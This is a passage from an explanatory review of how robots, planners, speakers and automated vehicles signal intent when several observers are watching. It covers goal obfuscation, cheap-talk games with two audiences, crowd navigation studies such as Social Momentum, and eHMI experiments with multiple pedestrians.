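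In the paper's example, a truck delivers two of four packages, which makes six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two at factory B. The cooperative observer has barcode data that show which factory a package came from, while the adversarial observer can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes both packages from A, the cooperative observer knows exactly which pair it has, and the adversarial observer still has to consider all six. If it takes one from each factory, the cooperative observer has four possible pairs to consider. The paper scores each plan by its "goal difference":

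goal difference = (goals possible for the adversarial observer − goals possible for the cooperative one) ÷ (number of candidate goals − 1)

Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1, the maximum. Taking one from each factory scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

One of their planners looks for the highest score achievable in a fixed number of steps. The other accepts any plan that leaves the cooperative observer with at most a chosen number of possible goals and the adversarial observer with at least another chosen number. In the conference version of the work, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) compared the planners' average scores in three test domains. The first planner scored highest on average, and a baseline planner that did not try to balance the observers scored lowest.

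This works only if the observers have different information. If they start with the same knowledge and perceive the same things, every plan narrows both lists of possible goals equally and scores 0. Even when their information differs, Kulkarni and colleagues warn that the agent may have to be less legible to its friends to hide its goal from its adversaries. In the score, one extra possible goal on the friend's list cancels one on the adversary's, though the two may not matter equally to the operator. The score also counts only what the observers know at the end, when it may be too late for the friend to help.

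Yammanuru and colleagues studied the same conflict in continuous movement. Their objective, which counts only what each observer can see, adds two sums:

total = sum over friendly observers of (weight × legibility) + sum over opposed observers of (weight × (1 − legibility))

If a friend with weight w and an opponent with weight u see the same stretch of the path and reason in the same way, they have the same legibility score L, and the total is u + (w − u) × L. The best path is then as clear as possible if the friend has more weight, and as unclear as possible if the opponent does. An intermediate level of clarity can be best only if the two see different things.

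Their simulations show how much this matters. Where the observers' areas overlapped only partly, the planner found a path that raised the friend's legibility from 0.438 on a straight line to 0.540, while the opponent saw nothing. It did much worse where one observer's area lay entirely inside the other's:

| Layout | Observer (weight) | Straight line | Planner's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's area inside opponent's | Friend (1) | 0.431 | 0.390 |
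| | Opponent (0.25) | 0.442 | 0.400 |
| Opponent's area inside friend's | Friend (0.25) | 0.442 | 0.369 |
| | Opponent (1) | 0.431 | 0.368 |

In both layouts the friend lost about as much legibility as the opponent did. When the friend was inside the opponent's area, the planner's path scored lower than a straight line on the paper's own objective, about 0.54 compared with 0.57, even though the friend had four times the opponent's weight. This is probably because the planner minimises a working cost that differs somewhat from the stated objective. An operator who valued the friend's understanding that highly would have done better with the straight line.

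These planners also assume that the opponent takes the robot's behaviour at face value. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an observer who knows an agent is trying to influence her may draw a different conclusion from the same act. Yammanuru and colleagues add that she may learn to recognise a trick the robot repeats.

### One speaker and two audiences

Economists have long studied audiences who ask why a speaker is telling them something. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two states the world is in and makes a claim about it to two audiences. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that making it doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff and that nobody can verify it or hold the speaker to it. Each audience then does what it believes is best for itself.

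An audience has reason to believe the speaker only if he would tell the truth in both states. When he speaks to an audience in private, this depends only on what he gains from that audience. In public he must tell both audiences the same thing, so the sum of his gains matters. The table applies these conditions to two of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, with invented numbers. Each number is the speaker's gain when an audience acts on the truth instead of the opposite claim, so a negative number gives him a reason to lie to that audience.

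| Speaker and true state | First audience | Second audience | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with high profits | Bond raters: +3 | Union: −1 | +2 |
| Firm with low profits | Bond raters: −1 | Union: +3 | +2 |
| Referee with a strong candidate | Employer: +1 | Candidate: +1 | +2 |
| Referee with a weak candidate | Employer: +1 | Candidate: −2 | −1 |

The firm always wants the bond raters to think that its profits are high, so that it gets a good rating, and the union to think that they are low. In private it would tell each audience this whether or not it was true, so neither learns anything. In public, a firm that lies to win over one audience loses more with the other than it gains. Telling the truth in public is worth 2 to the firm whether profits are high or low, so both audiences can believe what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

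The referee's position is the reverse. He has no reason to mislead the employer in a private letter. If the candidate is going to read it too, he is tempted to praise a weak candidate, and the temptation outweighs his reason to be frank with the employer. A favourable letter then tells the employer nothing. In Farrell and Gibbons's term, the second audience has "subverted" the first relationship. (A second audience can also do the opposite, if the speaker has so much to gain from honesty with one that it keeps him honest with the other.)

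If the speaker would be honest with each audience in private, he will also be honest in public, because if honesty doesn't hurt him with either audience, it can't hurt him overall. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the speaker three possible types and found cases where he could convey information in private but could make no credible public statement.

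Under these conditions, the audiences can reasonably believe the speaker, but they may still ignore what the speaker says. Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory in a laboratory experiment (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*). More information got through in games where honest communication was an equilibrium than in games where it was not, and adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first audience.

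### Private messages and comparing notes

A shared assistant can easily send each user a different private message. But the argument about private messages assumes that the users won't talk to each other. If the speaker expects them to share what he tells them, his private messages are effectively public, and his honesty depends on his total gain across all of them. This would help the bond raters and the union, since a firm that knows they talk has no reason to lie to either. It would hurt the employer, because a referee who expects the candidate to see the letter will write a less frank one. Confidentiality can therefore make the messages of an assistant that serves a company's interests more or less believable, depending on which lies would benefit the company.

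When users unexpectedly compare what an assistant told them, the effect depends on whether the messages conflict. If one friend in the group chat got the museum's opening hours and the others didn't, they may be annoyed, but all the messages can be true. If two messages contradict each other, at least one is false, and both users have reason to doubt what the assistant tells them next. Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model, so it doesn't measure this loss of trust. Sharing also undoes the planners' attempt to inform cooperative observers without informing adversarial ones. If the cooperative observer of the truck mentions that both packages came from factory A, the adversarial observer can narrow six possibilities to one. Yammanuru and her co-authors leave the case of observers who share information to future work.

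Sometimes the speaker would rather tell nobody. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay if she thinks her chances are about even, but will leave if she learns that she has lost. A boss who wants to keep both may therefore say nothing, even if a public statement would be credible. An assistant instructed to protect the boss's interests would have the same reason for silence. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when a speaker tells her something privately that could have been said in public. This matters for an assistant that normally posts to the whole group, because a private message from it already hints that somebody else isn't supposed to know.

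Later work suggests that neither channel is always better. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, consider listeners whose preferred actions differ from the speaker's. The speaker prefers private messages if the average difference is large, and public ones if it is small and the listeners' preferences are far apart, on opposite sides of his own. He can convey more by combining the two, since public statements commit him and private ones let him adapt to each listener.

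These results concern audiences who act separately, but the friends planning a weekend have to decide together. For collective decisions, *Going Public* (2026) finds that a speaker with limited power to commit never does better by talking privately. It contrasts this with a 2019 result by Chan and colleagues, in which a speaker trying to persuade a majority does better with private messages if he can fully commit in advance to how he will report what he knows. Software can sometimes make such a commitment more easily than a person can, because a developer can fix the reporting rule in code. Private messages would then help the persuader, but not necessarily the people in the chat.

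## Moving through crowds

Most of the planners described so far assume that observers stand still and watch, but people in a crowd are walking too. Each person chooses a path based on what she thinks the robot will do, and others then react to her. To predict where people will be in three seconds, a robot has to predict how they will respond to its next step.

### The freezing robot problem

A simple way to plan a robot's route through a crowd is to predict each person's path separately, as if the robot weren't there, and then look for a route that avoids all the predicted paths. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, such a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

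*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting individuals more accurately helps a robot get through a crowd only if the crowd is sparse. Some researchers tried this because forecasts become less certain over time. A planner can predict roughly where someone will be in one second, but its forecast for five seconds ahead may be a wide oval, and a dozen people's ovals can cover the whole floor. Even with perfect forecasts, though, two friends walking shoulder to shoulder would still block the robot's way. It would go round them or stop, although they would have been willing to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot whose planner didn't account for people making room hit the wall while trying to get out of their way.

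The planner's mistake is to treat the friends' path as fixed when it depends partly on the robot. Trautman and Krause instead predicted everyone's paths together, including the robot's. Their model multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths, then multiplies the result by a closeness factor for every pair at every moment:

closeness factor = 1 − α · exp(−d ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. The factor is near 1 when they are far apart and falls as they get closer. The planner looks for the combination of paths with the highest score, and the robot takes the first step of its own path. The planner then repeats the calculation with new observations.

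Suppose α is 1, 2h² is 0.5 metres, and only the moment of passing matters. The probabilities in the table are invented and are relative to everyone going straight.

| Combination of paths | Paths taken separately | Closeness factors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes straight, and the robot comes within 0.2 m of each friend | 1 | 0.33 × 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The robot makes a long detour round both | 0.15 | about 1 | 0.15 |
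| The friends part, and the robot passes 0.6 m from each | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.18 |

A planner that assumes the friends won't react to it evaluates only the first two rows. It takes the detour, or stops if a wall blocks the detour. The joint model also evaluates the third row and finds the gap that the friends would open.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, a robot made 488 runs across six metres of floor among 5 to 30 unscripted customers. At densities near one person per square metre, the robot performed about as well with the best version of the joint model as it did under a human's remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third kind of planner, which mainly reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people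 per square metre.

People can only make room for a robot they notice. In denser crowds, the customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot, a low base with a camera and a laptop, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. An operator had to stay within a few metres for safety, which probably influenced the crowd.

### When people don't make room

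A robot that relies on people to cooperate can get into trouble if they don't. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, studied 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. They built block towers, two people at a time, at tables around a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove between the tables. In each of five trials, the robot used a different method to predict their movements. One method ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep walking at the same velocity. The other two allowed for mutual adjustment.

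The researchers measured how much each party did to avoid future collisions. A positive score meant moving to prevent a collision, and a negative score meant moving towards one. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. Stratton and his co-authors suspect that the robots' size affected the scores. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227, and people in Michigan often ignored the robot and reached round it for their blocks. But the sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

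One of the cooperative predictors assumed that people would do as much to avoid the robot as it did to avoid them. Its average error was 1.51 metres in Michigan and 0.95 metres in Toulouse. Neither cooperative predictor clearly improved the team's productivity. Teams got more done when the robot ignored everyone than when it used either predictor, and people also moved most smoothly when it ignored them. Some participants said that the robot that ignored them seemed more predictable, which makes sense, since it never changed course because of them. However, it caused more discomfort than the robot with the better cooperative predictor, which had learned from recordings of real pedestrians.

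These results count against assuming that people will do half the work of avoiding collisions, though they don't refute Trautman's argument. Two people in about 12 square metres can usually walk round a robot that moves at no more than 0.3 metres a second, but people in a packed cafeteria may not have room to.

### Social Momentum

A robot can help people adjust by showing early which side it will pass them on, since they can't tell this from its destination. *Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) therefore presents a planner that communicates how the robot intends to avoid people.

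The planner uses angular momentum, a quantity from physics that describes how two moving bodies turn about each other. Leaving out a constant, the score for the robot and one person is:

passing score = x · v_y − y · v_x

Here x is how far ahead of the robot the person is, y is how far she is to its left, and v_x and v_y are the rates at which those distances are changing. Suppose she is 6 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left, and she and the robot are each moving towards the other at 1 metre per second. Then v_x is −2, v_y is 0, and the score is 0.4. The positive sign means she will pass on the robot's left. Dividing the score by the closing speed of 2 gives 0.2 metres, the gap between their centres as they pass if neither changes course.

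If the robot now drifts to its right at 0.3 metres per second, v_y becomes 0.3 and the score rises to 2.2, which indicates the same side much more clearly. If it drifts left instead, the score becomes −1.4, which means the robot has switched sides.

In outline, the planner works as follows:

1. It calculates the present score for each nearby person, to find the side on which each seems likely to pass.
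2. It lists the robot's possible moves and discards those that would cause a collision.
3. It recalculates everyone's score for each remaining move.
4. It gives no credit to a move that would switch the side for anyone. For other moves, it adds up the sizes of the scores, with more weight on people who are closer.
5. It adds credit for progress towards the destination, chooses the best move, and starts again.

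The robot reinforces whatever side people already seem to expect. This is less helpful when someone is walking straight at it, because the score is then zero and there is no side to reinforce. The planner in *Proactive Opinion Driven Robot Navigation Around Human Movers* (Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, 2023) breaks such deadlocks by committing to a side quickly, even without any sign that one side is better. It also commits quickly when the robot's own preference conflicts with the side the person has chosen, and she may then have to switch sides.

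The same swerve can signal opposite things to two people. Suppose A and B are walking side by side towards the robot, 6 metres away. A is 0.8 metres to the robot's left, B is 0.8 metres to its right, and everyone is moving at 1 metre per second. The robot could go straight between them, or drift to the right to show A more clearly which side it will pass on.

| Robot's drift to the right | Predicted gap from A | Predicted gap from B |
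|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 m, A on the robot's left | 0.80 m, B on the robot's right |
| 0.1 m/s | 1.10 m, A on the robot's left | 0.50 m, B on the robot's right |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.68 m, A on the robot's left | 0.10 m, B on the robot's left |

The larger drift is an unmistakable signal to A, but to B it looks as though the robot is about to cut across to her other side. If she responds by stepping towards A, she steps into the space the robot was going to use. The smaller drift doesn't mislead B, but it makes the robot's side clearer to A and less clear to B by the same amount. The passing scores are 1.6 and 1.6 in size without the drift and 2.2 and 1.0 with it, so the total stays at 3.2. Under Social Momentum, the small drift therefore scores no better than going straight, and the large one gets no credit. The robot goes straight, which is sensible, but it can't exaggerate its side for either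 person.

In simulations, Mavrogiannis and his co-authors found that their planner led to simpler patterns of paths weaving round one another than standard collision-avoidance methods did. Their user study suggested that observers find simpler patterns easier to interpret.

### Passing one person in a hallway

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested Social Momentum against four other planners in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Each of 45 people walked back and forth alone, putting stickers on easels at the two ends, while the robot came the other way. They did this six times with each planner and then rated the robot.

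The researchers also measured how long before the closest approach the two settled on a course that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart as they passed.

| Planner | What the robot makes clear | Time before closest approach | Competence, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | The side already emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Adaptive side | The side the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
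| Fixed side | A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| No signalling | Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | Which end of the hallway it is going to | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was useless here because the legibility formula produces a path straight down the middle, which doesn't show the person how to get past. People said that the robot that followed this path "ignored my location" and took the path they were on.

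The comparison of times is somewhat biased toward Social Momentum. That planner's passing score, divided by the closing speed, is the predicted gap that the researchers used to decide when a conflict was over. A planner that enlarges this gap will do well on the measure even if the person can't tell where the robot is going. The researchers also chose the measure after the experiment, because people's ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going didn't differ significantly between planners. The way people walked is better evidence. They changed speed less abruptly with all three side-signalling planners than with the planner that didn't signal.

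The robot and the person passed on the same customary side in 69% of encounters, and in at least 76% with the two planners that signalled no side and left the choice to the person. Yet the fixed-side planner, which ignored custom, resolved conflicts earlier than those two. An early signal, even for the wrong side, was more useful in this hallway than settling on the customary side late. People still rated the fixed-side robot as less competent than the two that adapted to them, and one complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

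Another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds before it with the adaptive-side planner and 0.81 seconds before it without signalling. The distracted walkers' ratings of the three robots didn't differ significantly, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit.

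### People who can't step aside

Mutual adjustment is fair only if both sides can adjust. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* describes focus groups in which 24 Amazon workers discussed how robots should pass people. The workers wanted priority to go to whoever had the heaviest load, the most restricted view or the least mobility. They also wanted robots to keep out of the way and to behave predictably, for instance by continuing in a straight line, but a robot often can't do both.

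One of the researchers also worked a shift moving carts in a warehouse without robots, and found that people already followed such a rule. Workers carrying nothing gave way to those with a load, and workers with empty pallet jacks gave way to those with full ones. They had little preference for passing on the right, because poles and pallets determined where there was room. A worker following another had to pass on the same side as the leader to avoid causing a jam. A planner that chooses a side separately for each person could break this last rule without causing a collision.

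Delivery robots on pavements meet people with a much wider range of abilities, and the methods above can fail them in different ways. A silent swerve gives a blind pedestrian no information, however legible it is to sighted people. If she doesn't know the robot is there, a planner that predicts she will move over is wrong. She may need a sound, which everyone else on the pavement will also hear.

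A wheelchair user may understand a robot's swerve and still be unable to respond to it. If the robot keeps left on a narrow pavement, a person on foot could get past by turning sideways or stepping off the kerb, but she can do neither. Even stopping, which planners usually treat as the safe choice, can trap her if the robot stops on the only ramp down to the road.

Children raise a different problem because they may run towards a robot that looks interesting. The hallway planners predicted that people would keep walking at their current velocity. Social Momentum infers from a person's movement which side they want to pass on, but a child who wants to touch the robot isn't trying to pass it.

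A planner could estimate how far each person can move and what they can perceive, and have the robot do more of the avoiding when either is limited. But it would have to detect those limits from a few seconds of video, and many are invisible. A safer default is to assume that nobody will move aside until they start to, though in a dense crowd this brings back the freezing problem.

### From small groups to dense crowds

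The hallway study had one person near the robot at a time, and Stratton and colleagues had two. They built on an earlier laboratory study of legible movement that used groups of three. Crowd density was about 0.09 people per square metre in the hallway and about 0.16 in the block-building study, compared with nearly 1 in the busiest cafeteria runs.

Small groups are good for comparing planners. The same person meets every planner in a balanced order, so differences in her responses are unlikely to come from her temperament or the time of day. This wasn't possible in the cafeteria trial because every run had a different crowd. Testing with one walker in a hallway can also show whether a signal is readable at all, and a signal that fails there is unlikely to work among twenty people.

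The conflict between A and B can't arise with one walker, because nobody else is there to receive a message meant for that person. Two people can produce the conflict, but not the chains of reactions that follow when someone steps aside into a third person's path. Stepping aside is also easy in a nearly empty room, and the laboratory robots moved at about a third of walking speed.

The participants were also unusual. Their average ages in the two hallway experiments were 22 and 24, and nobody in the analysed sessions of the block-building study was over 39. Each participant in the first hallway experiment passed the robot 30 times within 40 minutes, so most of the data come from people who had already met it, while many people on a pavement are meeting a robot for the first time. Goyal and colleagues are now moving their system into a university building, where it will encounter groups that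 nobody has arranged.

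## Signals meant for one person and seen by several

When a robot swerves to show which side it will take, the movement is the signal, so the robot can't change one without changing the other. An automated vehicle can signal separately from its movement with an external display, also called an external human-machine interface or eHMI. The display uses lights, text, sound or projections to signal to people outside what the vehicle is doing, and it replaces the nod or wave a driver uses to let someone cross. Designers have proposed pulsing light strips, messages on windscreens, robotic eyes and zebra crossings projected onto the road.

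A driver who waves someone across usually looks at that person, but most displays face everybody. Suppose two strangers are waiting to cross the same road, 10 metres apart, and a car is slowing down for the one farther along. A light strip on its bumper begins to pulse. The person it is stopping for is the addressee. The other, who is nearer to the car, is a bystander, but he sees the same light. If he takes it as an invitation and steps out, he will be in front of a car that is going to pass him before it stops. (If he stood beyond the addressee, the car would stop before it reached him, and the same mistake would probably do no harm.)

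Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2023), in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, reviewed 54 papers from 2014 to 2022 that discussed displays in traffic with several vehicles or pedestrians. They found seven problems, and the one that came up most often was that it was unclear whom a display was meant for.

| Problem | Papers | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
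| Unclear recipients | 30 | People can't tell whom the signal is for |
| Information overload | 15 | Too many signals compete for attention |
| Multi-lane safety | 14 | A signal from one car leads someone into the path of another |
| Group influence | 5 | People follow one another instead of checking the traffic |
| Visibility | 5 | Other people, vehicles or a poor angle hide the display |
| Audibility | 3 | Sounds overlap, or traffic drowns them out |
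| Privacy | 1 | A message for one person reveals something about her to others |

These counts measure how much researchers worry about each problem, not how often it happens. Only eight of the 30 papers on unclear recipients tested displays with more than one vehicle or pedestrian.

### "Stopping" and "walk"

A car's display can show what the car is doing, such as "Braking", or what the pedestrian should do, such as "Walk". Researchers call the first kind of message allocentric and the second egocentric. According to Tran and colleagues, people rate instructions as clearer and respond to them faster because they don't have to work out what the car's behaviour means for them.

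When a bystander can also see the signal, it is safer if people have to work out for themselves whether to cross. "Braking" is true for everyone who reads it. The bystander may still wrongly assume that the car will stop before it reaches him, but he has to reach that conclusion himself, and he may look at the car's speed as he does. "Walk" is an instruction he can follow without working anything out, and it is bad advice for him even though it is good advice for the pedestrian it was meant for.

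An instruction also covers things the car doesn't control. A stopped car can accurately show that it has stopped, but "Walk" suggests that the rest of the road is safe too, including the next lane, where a human driver may not have seen the pedestrian. For these reasons, and because of liability concerns, guidance such as a 2018 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization has moved away from displays that give advice or instructions.

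Removing the display wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because everyone on the pavement can also see the car slow down, and it may not be slowing for a pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, studied how people cross when an automated car brakes for the traffic ahead and when it brakes for them.

### When the car stops for someone else

In 2021, Dey and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether pedestrians would act on a car's signal meant for someone else. Each participant stood on a pavement 10 metres from a computer-controlled pedestrian while a car approached with one of four light-band displays. The car might stop for either of them. The displays generally made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was yielding to the other pedestrian, according to *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using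 a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024). *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) links this effect to yielding messages that don't specify who they are for.

One of the four displays did better. It combined the light band with markings projected onto the road, which showed first where the car would stop and then a zebra crossing at that spot. With this display, people were less willing to cross when the car was stopping for someone else and could tell more easily whom it was yielding to. The projection marks a location rather than identifying a person, and each person can compare that location with where she is standing.

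The same uncertainty that makes some bystanders step out too soon can keep others on the kerb. In a video study by Wilbrink and colleagues, people were less willing to cross when there were other pedestrians on either side of them than when they met the car alone. Mark Colley and his colleagues compared nine external display designs on a four-lane street, with virtual pedestrians 5 metres to the participant's left and right. People were less willing to cross, and felt less safe, when the car drove past them and stopped for the pedestrian on the right.

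### Signals on the car, in the street and on the pedestrian

In most of these experiments the other pedestrian was a computer character. Tran and colleagues instead put two real people, strangers to each other, into the same virtual street. They stood 10 metres apart on a pavement with no marked crossing, and a car approached at 50 kilometres an hour. It stopped for one of them, or for neither. Each of the 25 participants whose data the researchers kept experienced both positions, with no display and with three different ones:

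- **On the car:** a light band swept inwards once the car was 20 metres from the person it was stopping for, and the car projected a zebra crossing when it had stopped.
- **In the street:** lights in the kerb beside each pedestrian showed red or green.
- **On the pedestrian:** simulated smart glasses showed each person her own warning or "Safe to cross" message, and added a zebra crossing that both people could see.

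The researchers timed how long people took to enter the road after the car began to brake. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Participant's position | Car stops for | No display | Car | Kerb | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the car | Participant | 10.95 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| Nearer the car | Other person | 11.84 | 10.01 | 5.68 | 7.28 |
| Farther away | Participant | 8.21 | 8.24 | 5.64 | 7.16 |
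| Farther away | Other person | 8.88 | 8.45 | 8.36 | 9.04 |

The kerb lights led to faster crossings than the display on the car in every situation but the last. This was partly because the kerb lights and the glasses changed when the car was 40 metres away, while the car's own yielding signal came on at 20 metres. The researchers had delayed the car's signal, hoping that people would watch how the car moved instead of responding to the light too early.

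The delay didn't prevent the mistake. Two participants thought the sweeping light was meant for them and began to cross in front of a car that was stopping for the other person. One recalled, "I almost walked into it, thinking it would stop for me." At the rate the car was braking, it would still have been doing about 25 kilometres an hour when it passed the nearer pedestrian. Two people out of 25 is too few to estimate how common such errors would be on a real street, but both had already seen a video explaining the displays, which a passer-by wouldn't have.

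The projected crossing had a different drawback. Seven participants associated it with one particular person, as the designers intended, but five said it left the other pedestrian unsure whether the car had noticed her. Someone refused to cross with the car's display on in three trials, and in all three the car had stopped for the other person. One of these participants said the projection felt so targeted that the car's attention must have been elsewhere. A more specific signal is therefore more informative for the person it addresses, but a bystander may learn from it only that the car has seen somebody else.

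The glasses avoided this because the bystander got a message too. Fifteen participants remarked on how distinctly the glasses addressed each person, and five said they were less troubled by the car stopping for someone else when they had their own signal to wait for. The kerb lights also gave each person a separate signal, but 15 participants found it confusing to see one stretch of kerb turn green while another stayed red, and one compared it to a broken pedestrian crossing.

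On average, participants ranked the glasses slightly ahead of the kerb lights and the car's display, and all three well ahead of no display. Glasses are the hardest of the three to rely on in practice because they don't help people who don't own a pair. People can also follow the glasses instead of using their own judgment. One participant admitted that they had followed the instructions in the glasses instead of responding to what the car was doing.

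People also used each other as signals. Twelve participants said that the other pedestrian had influenced them, mostly when the car had stopped for that person and not for them. Some felt safer setting off when that person did. This is reasonable if the car has stopped completely, but it depends on the first person being right. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, had three virtual pedestrians walk into the road even though the approaching car was signalling that it wouldn't yield. This affected how the 18 participants crossed, so one person who misreads a display can mislead others who never looked at it.

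### One light for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion about broadcast signals. In virtual reality, 40 people each crossed a road on foot, rode a bicycle past a junction, and turned left in a car they drove themselves. The automated cars either had no display or had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield. Some scenes were otherwise empty, some had pedestrians standing at the roadside, and in some another road user cut across the participant's path.

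With the light band, participants felt safer, trusted the cars more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort. Ratings differed by role overall, but the light's benefit was much the same in all three roles, except on a measure of usability. The researchers conclude that a single design can serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, which would spare manufacturers from fitting separate displays for each.

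This result is compatible with Dey and his colleagues' finding because the two experiments varied different things. *eHMI for All* varied the participant's role, but the car always yielded to the participant and never to the pedestrians at the roadside, who were there as a distraction. Participants who assumed that the light was meant for them were therefore always right. Dey and his colleagues kept the role the same and varied whom the car was stopping for, so the same assumption was sometimes wrong. A light can be easy for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers to understand and still mislead people it isn't meant for.

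An experiment by Hübner and colleagues, described by Tran and colleagues, comes closer to combining the two. An automated vehicle dealt with a pedestrian and a human driver at the same time. When it signalled that one of them could go first, most participants in the other position felt that it was wrongly addressing them, so having different roles evidently doesn't prevent this confusion.

### Several cars at once

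On a wide road, a car's signal can mislead the pedestrian it is meant for, because another car is coming in a different lane. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, with 45 people who crossed a virtual four-lane street while a headset tracked their eyes. The automated cars had no display, showed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or showed an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). Some cars yielded and others didn't.

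Descriptions demanded more attention than instructions, with people looking longer at the display on the car they were dealing with and also looking more widely at cars in the other lane. But instructions led to more misjudgments when the signals in the two lanes differed. These errors happened mainly when a yielding car in the other lane displayed its signal and the pedestrian applied it to the car that was in the way.

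Neither kind of message is better on both counts, but a few extra glances are usually less serious than stepping in front of a moving car. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since they were 20 to 28 years old and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. If "Walk" in the wrong lane misled some of them, it would probably mislead children and hurried commuters more often.

One remedy is to have a single car signal for all of them. In these designs, vehicles exchange data, and a car changes its message if the data indicate that something is coming in the next lane. Tran and colleagues report mixed results so far, partly because people aren't used to the idea that one car might have information about what another is about to do. The cars would also have to agree on which one should signal, and the signal could be false if a connection were lost.

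Another remedy is to show each pedestrian only the signals that concern her. In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) had 40 people cross a virtual shared space, a street with few formal priority rules, while automated cars approached from both sides. Either car, both or neither might yield. A light band on each car signalled to everyone nearby that the car would yield. Simulated smart glasses instead drew the relevant car's path on the road. When that car braked, the glasses shortened the path and added a white line where the car would stop.

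Both displays were better than none, and the glasses did better than the light band. Using the two together kept the advantages of the glasses without adding to people's mental workload, which matters on a street where only some people have glasses. It is less clear why the glasses did better, because unlike the light band, they both sent the message to one person and showed where the car would stop. The projected crossing in the 2021 experiment also worked by showing a stopping place, and everyone could see it, so much of the glasses' benefit may come from showing where the car will stop and not from privacy. An experiment that showed the white line to everyone could settle this.

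### What people in different countries want

People who live in different countries might also expect different displays. In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, Wesseling (2025) surveyed people in China, Germany and the United States about seven technologies, including displays and light strips on the car, directed sound, wearable assistants, smart streets and augmented reality. Displays on the car, smart streets and augmented reality scored highest for trust and usability in all three countries. But Germans and Americans consistently favoured displays, while Chinese participants were keener on wearable assistants and augmented reality.

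Wesseling then tested designs in virtual reality in China and Germany. Displays with symbols worked best in Germany, while both symbols and human-like displays were suitable in China. In another comparison, people in both countries found familiar traffic signs and road markings more intuitive than designs based on supposedly innate reactions, but pedestrians preferred the signs and drivers preferred the markings. Wesseling takes this as a reason to adapt displays to the road user's role. This is in some tension with the single light band in *eHMI for All*, though a light can help road users in every role, as Colley and his colleagues found, even if some of them may prefer another design.

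Wesseling recommends common hardware with software that adapts the messages to each region. This would suit a car that crosses a border, but it wouldn't help much when a local resident and a tourist are waiting at the same kerb. A robot's setting for passing on the left or right has the same limitation.

Survey respondents in all three countries also preferred messages framed from the road user's point of view, such as "Walk." This is hard to reconcile with the safety evidence. People asked which message they would like to receive naturally imagine that it is meant for them, and in that case they are right to want an instruction. The instruction is a problem only when they see one meant for someone else. Designers should therefore give this preference less weight than experiments in which the car sometimes stops for someone else.

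### Are the designs converging?

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for agreement in 620 publications, along with companies' designs and official regulations. They found that the field has converged on a core of simple visual cues that make a vehicle's intention clear, but remains divided on how to implement them and on whether cars need external displays at all. Part of the difficulty is that virtual reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Nearly all the experiments above took place in virtual reality headsets, which is a reason for caution about their results.

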